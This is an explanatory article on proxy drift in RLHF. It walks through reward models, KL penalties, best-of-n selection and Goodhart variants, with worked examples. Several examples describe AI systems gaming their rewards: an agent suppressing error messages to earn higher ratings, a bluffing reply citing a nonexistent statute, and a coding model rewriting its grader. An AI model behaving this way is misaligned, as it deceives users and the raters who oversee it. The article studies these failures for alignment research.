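# Proxy drift in AI alignment: how human preference judgments and annotator ratings diverge from the goals they stand for

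## From what people want to what a model is trained on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models that predict text. Developers then train them further to give answers that are useful to people, which requires a measure of usefulness that a computer can apply many thousands of times. Nobody has a direct measure, so developers use stand-ins, including paid raters' choices between two answers, the scores of a second model that imitates those raters, and users' clicks on a thumbs-up button. Each stand-in is a proxy, and what it stands for, such as correct and useful answers, is the target. Proxy drift is the widening gap between the two as a system gets better at scoring well on the proxy.

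The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The law is usually quoted in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. It covers at least four distinct mechanisms and doesn't predict how severe the problem will be or how soon it will appear.

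### One question and its stand-ins

Suppose a client asks a freelance designer to sign an indemnity clause, which would make her pay for the client's losses. She pastes the clause into a chatbot and asks, "Is this contract clause safe to sign?" She needs to know whether it could cost her more than she can afford. That depends on her insurance, the law where she works and whether the rest of the contract caps her liability, but her message includes little of this information.

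An annotator, whom the developer pays to compare or score answers, later sees the message with two replies. Reply A calls the clause standard, gives some tidy reasons and tells her to go ahead. Reply B calls the clause dangerous unless the contract caps her liability, and asks for the rest of the document. A lawyer with enough time would pick B, but an annotator with a few minutes and no legal training might well pick A because it reads as the more complete answer. The reward model, which predicts which output raters prefer, learns from this choice and thousands like it that raters tend to prefer replies resembling A. The policy, the assistant under training, then learns to write replies like A, including to people whose contracts don't cap their liability.

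In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. The true reward (their "oracle reward") is what developers really want the model to optimise, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it typically requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human rating is an individual's judgment under time pressure. The trained proxy is a cheap automatic score derived from such judgments, usually the output of a reward model. The study's raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time, and ten minutes to judge a computer program.

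Errors can enter at every step between what people want and what a model is trained on, and the documentation of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows several. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors and asking them to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. They acknowledged that the contractors' interpretations could differ from the users' intentions. The researchers also deliberately created a gap before any rating began. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but told raters in the final evaluations to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

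Two of these contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects legitimate differences in taste. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two hurried annotators can both wrongly pick reply A.

The reward model adds another approximation, because it is trained to predict raters' choices. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another about as often, so the models did well by the usual measure, which is agreement with raters. But that measure doesn't show whether the raters were right. Wen and colleagues could check this in a programming task, where they also measured correctness. In a pilot, their raters tested each program with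 an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers built a proxy that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness, meaning a pass on every test, correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49, so the proxy matched the raters' judgments, including their mistakes, more closely than correctness did.

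In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this reason. He also passes on a breakdown of the errors by John Schulman, one of the method's developers, into approximation error (the reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly), estimation error (it overfits a finite set of comparisons) and optimisation error (the policy is trained too hard against it). All three arise after the annotator has chosen. A reward model free of the first two would still score reply A higher if the annotators preferred it.

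### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the chain above into a training procedure. In the first step of training InstructGPT, contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting policy. A policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt.

At the second step contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

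P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the recorded pairs. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own sample answers had an average reward of zero.

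The formula also determines what a reward point means. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the reassuring reply about the contract, that reply scores one point higher than the other, whether the mistake would cost the designer nothing or her savings. The score reflects how often people choose a reply and doesn't separately measure the stakes.

The third step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can alternate the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. But most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used responses from the earlier, supervised models, so many of the responses the reward model scored in the third step were of a kind rare in its training data.

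To stop the policy from wandering off, developers subtract a penalty. Writing π for the policy under training, π₀ for the starting policy, x for a prompt and y for a response, the objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses that the new policy writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. A model that used to answer "yes" and "no" equally often and now always answers "yes" has moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets the price of moving. OpenAI's version added a further term that kept the model in practice on ordinary text, because RLHF had lowered its scores on some public benchmarks.

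This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, restate:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The exponential magnifies errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores reply A one point too high relative to reply B, the ideal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are 2.7 times too high with β = 1, 7.4 times too high with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times too high with β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that the effect of using a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

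The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in any direction, whether towards better answers or towards flattering ones. *Controllable AI* (2026) states that it "does not repair a stale or exploitable reward". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed scoring model to stand in for the true reward. In that set-up, the penalty did not measurably improve the score at a given KL divergence.

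The proxy remains even when developers drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular simplification, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the model is still fitted to the annotators' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in methods of this type.

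### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimise against a proxy without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With n = 16, the designer would see the reply out of 16 that the reward model scored highest.

This selection changes the distribution of responses that users see, so it has a KL divergence too, and the standard formula is

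KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the highest-scoring of n responses from a model gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the model's own is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is zero for n = 1, about 1.84 nats for n = 16 (2.773 − 0.938), and still only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. To derive the formula, let u be the probability that a response outscores a fresh draw from the same model. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and picking the best of n multiplies the density at u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, which is log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u among those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

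The derivation treats u as continuous, which in effect assumes that no single response has much probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small for long replies. If no response has a probability above one in a million, their bound implies an error below 0.0005 nats at n = 16.

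Researchers use the formula to place best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one axis. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats KL divergence as a budget for optimisation effort, and past a certain budget, performance on the true reward can level off or fall.

### What "drift" can mean

Researchers use "drift" to mean several things, sometimes including the KL divergence itself. Three senses matter for the relation between proxy and target.

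A fixed gap is a disagreement that exists before any optimisation and does not change. If annotators prefer reply A to the one a lawyer would choose, and would still prefer it next year, the gap between their judgment and the lawyer's is constant. Researchers can measure it by having both rate the same replies.

From here on, "proxy drift" means a gap between the proxy score and actual quality that widens under optimisation. Suppose that 5% of the starting policy's replies are falsely reassuring, and that the reward model overrates only those. The reward model looks accurate on the starting policy's output because such replies are rare. Training then raises their share to 50%. The annotators, the reward model and the law have not changed, but the proxy score now badly overstates the quality of the replies users get.

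The third sense is change over time in the rater or the target. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people who grade model outputs revise their criteria as they see more of them. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a system or its judge has changed. Its test cases are a switch to a different judge model and a stricter scoring prompt. Giving less weight to old preference data can help with a reward that has become outdated, but not with one that was exploitable from the start.

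Close agreement between a proxy and its target does not guarantee a good result after training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained language models using rewards from various LLM judges, then had stronger reference judges score the results. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as its training judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference judges. Agreement still helped predict how well training would work, and some very weak judges did real harm. The reference judges are also language models, so their scores are themselves proxies, though better ones.

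Proxy drift does not necessarily make a model worse. If the proxy score rises by ten points while true quality, on the same scale, rises by three, the gap has widened but users are still better off. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when further gains on the proxy lower true quality. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting, because the policy improves on the proxy even on fresh prompts and the problem is the metric itself.

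"Proxy drift" is a descriptive label. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an optimised proxy that "drifts from the true objective", but only to explain Goodhart's law. Researchers mostly write about "overoptimisation" or "reward hacking", and Aouad and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. In practice, "reward hacking" is the broader term. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies it to human feedback, AI feedback and automatically checked rewards, and also to cases that involve no human judgment, such as a coding model that rewrites the program that grades it.

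### Feedback signals in 2026

RLHF in its 2022 form is now one method among several. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, developers reward the model when its output passes a rule-based check or a test suite. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's technical report on its models, describes this method for easy-to-verify tasks. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the model itself, which grades responses against written rubrics and trains as writer and judge together, with a small set of human annotations. The contract question is one of these other tasks. A rubric item such as "notes that the liability cap is missing" is more precise than asking which reply is better, but someone has to think of the criterion, and a person or model has to decide whether a reply meets it.

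AI developers still use human raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and describes post-training as aiming at the values in a written constitution. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs, along with synthetic data and material made with experienced professionals. It does not specify which of these are used to produce a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes changes to how responses were graded during reinforcement learning among the model's alignment improvements. Users' clicks can also serve directly as a reward, as when OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

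## Why honest ratings can miss the goal

Training passes on the mistakes of tired or careless annotators, but the proxy can also diverge from the target when every annotator is careful and sincere. Researchers have formally modeled three ways this can happen: ratings can leave out something that matters, raters can see too little of what the system did, and training can combine the choices of people who want different things.

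### Omitted attributes

Suppose the value of an answer is √(effort on accuracy) + √(effort on clarity), where the square roots represent diminishing returns, and the assistant has 100 units of effort to spend. An even split gives the highest value, 14.1. Now suppose raters judge clarity perfectly but cannot check accuracy, so the reward depends on clarity alone. Training then moves the assistant from an even split to spending all 100 units on clarity. The proxy, √(effort on clarity), rises from 7.1 to 10, while the true value falls from 14.1 to 10.

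This is a small case of a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a system a proxy that counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a shared, limited resource. The system increases the proxy score as far as the resource allows. If it settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

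How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. In the example, effort cannot go below zero, so the value never drops below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss can grow without limit. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

True value can rise before it falls. If the assistant starts with 90 units on accuracy and 10 on clarity, rewarding clarity raises the value from 12.6 to 14.1 and then lowers it to 10. The same thing happens in the paper's model of a recommender system, where the designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Rewarding only two of these, whichever two they are, helps for a while and then does harm. The harm also starts slowly. From an even split,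 moving the first ten units from accuracy to clarity lowers the value by 0.07 points, while moving the last ten lowers it by 2.6.

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. With 10 units on accuracy and 90 on clarity, an extra unit of accuracy is worth three times as much as one of clarity, so it makes sense to reward accuracy for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding whatever people currently care about most brings improvement, provided the system wastes nothing and people update the proxy before the system has moved far. Developers do something similar when they collect fresh comparisons between rounds of training, but this helps only if the raters notice what is missing.

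Ignoring an attribute completely is an extreme case. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a system follows partly the reward and partly the true goal. With an equal mix of the two, clarity gets a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. Effort then splits 20/80 between accuracy and clarity, and the value is 13.4. They prove that such a system never puts more than the ideal effort into an attribute the evaluation omits, and normally puts in less. They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and twenty tools in 190, and checking budgets don't grow that fast. But this argument counts all pairs equally, and many of them may hardly matter.

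The main doubt about these models is their assumption of a single shared budget. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists distinguish between tasks that compete, where effort on one makes the other harder, and tasks that help each other, where it makes the other easier. Accuracy and clarity may well help each other, since writing an argument clearly can expose a mistake in it. Suppose each unit spent on clarity also does half a unit's work for accuracy. The best plan is then to put all 100 units into clarity, which gives a value of 17.1, compared with 15.7 for an even split. Wang and Huang expect such links to weaken the distortion without removing it, but in this example it disappears.

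Budgets also grow as models improve. An assistant that spends 200 units entirely on clarity reaches 14.1, the same as the balanced assistant with 100. Its users would see no decline, although a balanced split of the 200 units would give them 20.

A proxy can also reward the wrong thing. A rater might reward clarifying questions because they usually lead to better answers, and end up with an assistant that keeps asking them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its goal but then has to wait a very long time before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment spent at an intermediate step, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying at that step forever.

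### Partial observation

An annotator who sees only an agent's log or final message has to guess what else happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who knows exactly what she wants but sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it favours whichever policy looks best to her.

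In the main example, an agent sets up a computer. Installing the graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the graphics chip. In this version of the example, the installation works half the time. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages so a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure is slightly worse for the user, with a total of −5.

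Suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, which she values at −5, and an 80% chance that it never tried, which she values at 1. The expected value she assigns to such a log is then 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

| What the agent does | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Logs errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
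| Hides errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 5.4 |

Hiding errors makes the outcome worse, but it earns the agent a higher rating unless the rater thinks a log showing no errors has more than an 83% chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues also simulated the example on a small scale with an artificial rater, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

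They call this deceptive inflation. They define it using overestimation, the amount by which the rater's estimate of an outcome's value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Regardless of intent, a policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if both its average overestimation and its rated value are higher.

Overjustification is the opposite problem, in which a policy gives up true value to avoid being underrated. Both its average underestimation and its true value are lower than the reference policy's. Suppose that installing Python is worth 1 point, adding the numerical library NumPy brings the total to 6, and a failed attempt to add it reduces the total to 0. The attempt works half the time. A successful installation is silent by default, and the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success. A long log would prove success, but having to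 read it lowers the value to the user by a point. The quiet method is worth 3.0, but the rater values it at 0.75. The method with the long log is worth 2.5 and is rated at 2.5, so training favours it.

Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in their model when the same events always produce the same log. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show one or both of these problems relative to the truly best one.

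The weakest assumption is that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. If she learned that the agent always suppresses errors, she would read a silent log as a failure, value the hiding policy at its true 3.0, and prefer the honest one. A rater who knows the policy and reasons perfectly makes no error on average, though Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Much therefore depends on how quickly real raters learn what the agent is doing, which the model does not specify.

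A rater who suspects that silence hides failure can still prefer the worse behavior, because suspicion doesn't tell them what the agent did. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, which earns 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values that choice at −4.4, and so prefers an openly logged attempt that is worth −2.5.

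Developers could instead estimate what raters believe and correct for it. In three of four small simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, this correction found the best one. In the fourth, several sets of preferences fitted the rater's choices equally well, so even a correct account of her beliefs wasn't enough to determine what she wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the idea but concedes that nobody can specify such beliefs precisely in practice.

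### Pooled disagreement

Raters can also see everything, judge it well by their own lights, and disagree. Suppose 70% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 5. B has the higher average value, 1.5 against 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, members of the majority choose A 73.1% of the time and members of the minority choose it 0.7% of the time. A therefore wins

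0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51.4% of comparisons,

and a reward model fitted to those comparisons gives A the slightly higher score.

The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the result, because its members already choose B almost every time. If B were worth 50 to them instead of 5, its average value would rise to 15, but A would still win 51.2% of comparisons. A's lead is small, however, and B would win most comparisons if the majority valued A at 0.8 rather than 1.

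Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the general result for ratings affected by "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. If the reward model can give each response any score and is fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, its scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here, a response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses.

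The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry model fits data. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response match the wins it actually gets:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a beats b),

where σ(r(a) − r(b)) is the Bradley–Terry prediction of how often a beats b, and P is how often it really does. The left side goes up with r(a), so responses that win more often overall must have higher scores. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own model, raters always choose the response they value more, without noise. A would then win 70% of comparisons in the example, and strength of feeling would have no effect at all.

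With three or more responses, the result also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, C second and A third. C is a slightly worse version of B. If raters always choose according to their rankings, A beats each rival 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, which raises B's average win rate to 70% and gives it the top score. If the developer removes C, A takes the lead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to always pick the option that beats every other one head to head among the known faults of Borda voting that RLHF inherits.

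A more realistic example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This spares most users a little reading, but poorer students may miss out on aid they need to afford college.

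Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking still matches average value when raters disagree, as long as their departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The ranking can diverge from average value when a few responses matter far more to some people than to others. Even then, average value isn't obviously the right target, and the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

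Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to any continuous model of how people choose.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the loss when raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If the largest possible difference in value is 5, as in the example, and each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average when there are many possible responses. RLHF without a KL limit always achieves at least about 16%. In the example, choosing A achieves a little under half. A KL limit can make RLHF's worst case far worse, but the proof relies on a case where raters mostly compare responses that the starting policy almost never produces.

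Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average, achieves the best possible guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' model. Another approach, in *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026), is to use training losses that imitate voting rules other than Borda's. But any rule that simply favours the response that wins most comparisons would still choose A over B in the two-response example.

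It could help to have the same people compare A and B many times, since their consistency would reveal a gap of 5 for the minority and 1 for the majority. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeats this would need. The method assumes that people are more consistent when they care more, which is doubtful. Someone might choose the shorter of two replies every time and hardly care about the difference. The method also assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people.

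The Borda result is an idealisation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real comparisons are sparse and that a real reward model has to generalise across prompts. Under other assumptions, RLHF can behave better or worse. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority on every pair if a single rater judges each comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of features can contradict even a unanimous preference.

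Siththaranjan and colleagues found an effect of conflicting ratings in real comparison data, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices. When they predicted a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the low end, the rate fell from 25% to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The ratings conflicted because the raters had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary disagreement between raters matters.

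### What the models leave open

These models show the conditions under which honest ratings can produce a wrong proxy. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would not change the outcome of any worked example, because none of them depends on a shortage of data. Giving annotators more time or fuller logs could help when they miss inaccuracies or hidden failures, but not when they already see everything and want different things.

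None of the models shows how often such failures occur or how large they are, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Even a proof that distortion is inevitable doesn't establish its size. In Wang and Huang's model, a system that gives 90% weight to the true goal and 10% to the reward divides its effort about 45/55 between accuracy and clarity, and loses roughly 0.1% of the achievable value. Estimating the real loss would require measuring how much raters fail to check, what they assume when evidence is missing, and how strongly the outvoted minority feels.

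## When optimising a proxy makes the result worse

Training against an imperfect proxy can improve a system at first and damage it later, even if neither the proxy nor the target changes. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible replies. The version below makes the third reply rarer.

### Three replies to one question

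Suppose the assistant can answer the designer's question about the indemnity clause with a careful reply, a vague reply or a bluff. In the careful reply, it warns her that the clause is dangerous unless the contract caps her liability. In the vague reply, it tells her that contracts vary. In the bluff, it cites a statute that doesn't exist and tells her to sign. The replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for true quality, and 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for how authoritative they sound. The reward is 60% quality and 40% authoritative sound, so the careful reply gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, the vague reply gets 0.48 and the bluff gets 0.64. The starting policy gives the careful and vague replies 49.5% of the time each, and the bluff 1% of the time.

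Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy's probabilities are proportional to the starting ones times exp(reward/β), so a lower β means stronger optimisation. With β = 0.05, and with rewards measured relative to the careful reply's, the weights are

- careful: 0.495
- vague: 0.495 × exp(−0.14/0.05) = 0.0301
- bluff: 0.01 × exp(0.02/0.05) = 0.0149

These add up to 0.5400, which gives probabilities of 91.66%, 5.57% and 2.76%. Average quality is 0.9166 × 0.9 + 0.0557 × 0.6 + 0.0276 × 0.4 = 0.869, up from 0.747 at the start. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

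| β | Careful | Vague | Bluff | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.551 | 0.747 |
| 0.05 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.613 | 0.869 |
| 0.03 | 95.4% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.619 | 0.879 |
| 0.005 | 47.6% | 0.0% | 52.4% | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Weak optimisation mostly replaces vague replies with careful ones, because the reward for careful replies is 0.14 higher. Strong optimisation also replaces careful replies with bluffs, even though the reward for a bluff is only 0.02 higher. As β decreases, quality peaks near β = 0.03, drops below its starting level at about β = 0.0065 and then approaches 0.40, while the reward keeps rising. Best-of-n sampling has the same effect, with average quality falling from 0.867 with 5 draws to 0.826 with 16 and 0.583 with 100.

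Over the starting policy's replies, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.94, so a developer who checked this reward model on those replies would be satisfied with it.

The bluff's rarity gives less protection against training than one might expect. In the formula, the β at which bluffs overtake careful replies falls only from 0.0051 to 0.0015 when the bluffs' starting rate falls from 1% to one in a million. Best-of-n is more sensitive to rarity, since a 50% chance of drawing at least one bluff takes 69 draws at a rate of 1% and about 693,000 at one in a million. Real training probably lies in between, because it can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce.

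### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the ratings. A reply can get a top rating because it is good or because the rater was in a generous mood, and the replies with the highest ratings usually benefited from both. Their true quality is therefore lower on average than their ratings suggest.

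Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation leads to replies unlike those on which the proxy worked. Among ordinary answers to medical questions, those with three references may well be better than those with none. A reward model that has learned this might oversimplify the relationship and give its highest score to an answer with forty references, most of them irrelevant. The relationship itself can also change past some point, for example if raters check short programs carefully but assume that very long ones work. The bluff in the three-reply example is an extremal case, because the reward is a good guide to quality except at its highest value.

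In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish intervening on the proxy in this way from selecting on it. If a developer only picks the longest of several answers a model has already written, that answer may still tend to be the most informative.

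Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose a developer pays annotators a bonus for agreeing with their colleagues. Some may then choose the reply they expect others to pick instead of the one they think is better. Agreement goes up, but the ratings become less informative. A capable policy could also be the adversary. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

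The four kinds can occur together, but they call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

### Errors that are only noise

Let V be a reply's true quality and X the rating error, so that the proxy is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normal with mean zero, and have variances s² and t². For a reply with proxy score u, the probability density of a true quality v is proportional to

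exp(−v²/2s²) · exp(−(u − v)²/2t²).

Completing the square turns this into a single normal curve, centred on

E[V | U = u] = u · s²/(s² + t²).

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A proxy score of 3 then predicts a true score of 1.5, and a proxy score of 6 predicts 3. The proxy increasingly overstates quality, but predicted quality keeps rising with the score, so this kind of noise causes proxy drift but never overoptimisation, where the curve turns down. With both variances equal to 1, the ideal policy at a KL divergence of d nats gains 2√d on the proxy and √d in true quality. At 4 nats, it has gained 4 points on the proxy and 2 in true quality.

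The Bayesian correction matters when some ratings are noisier than others. Suppose one reply scores 3 from a single rater, and another averages 2.5 across four raters with independent errors. Averaging cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The second reply is the better choice despite its lower score, because its predicted quality is 2.5 × 1/1.25 = 2.0, compared with 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for the first.

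The result depends on the error being independent of quality, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which very good and very bad replies are rated exactly, while replies within one standard deviation of the average get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. If a developer keeps only replies that score above 1, their average true quality works out at 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because about 97% of the replies that pass are middling ones overrated by chance.

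### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the most extreme errors also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas a normal distribution has a light tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful.

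A reply's score can be modelled as the sum of its quality and an independent error. If both are light-tailed, both usually contribute to a very high score. But if the error has a much heavier tail than quality, a very high score is almost certainly due to an enormous error and carries little information about quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the average quality of replies scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all replies as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected replies are on average no worse than they would be without optimisation.

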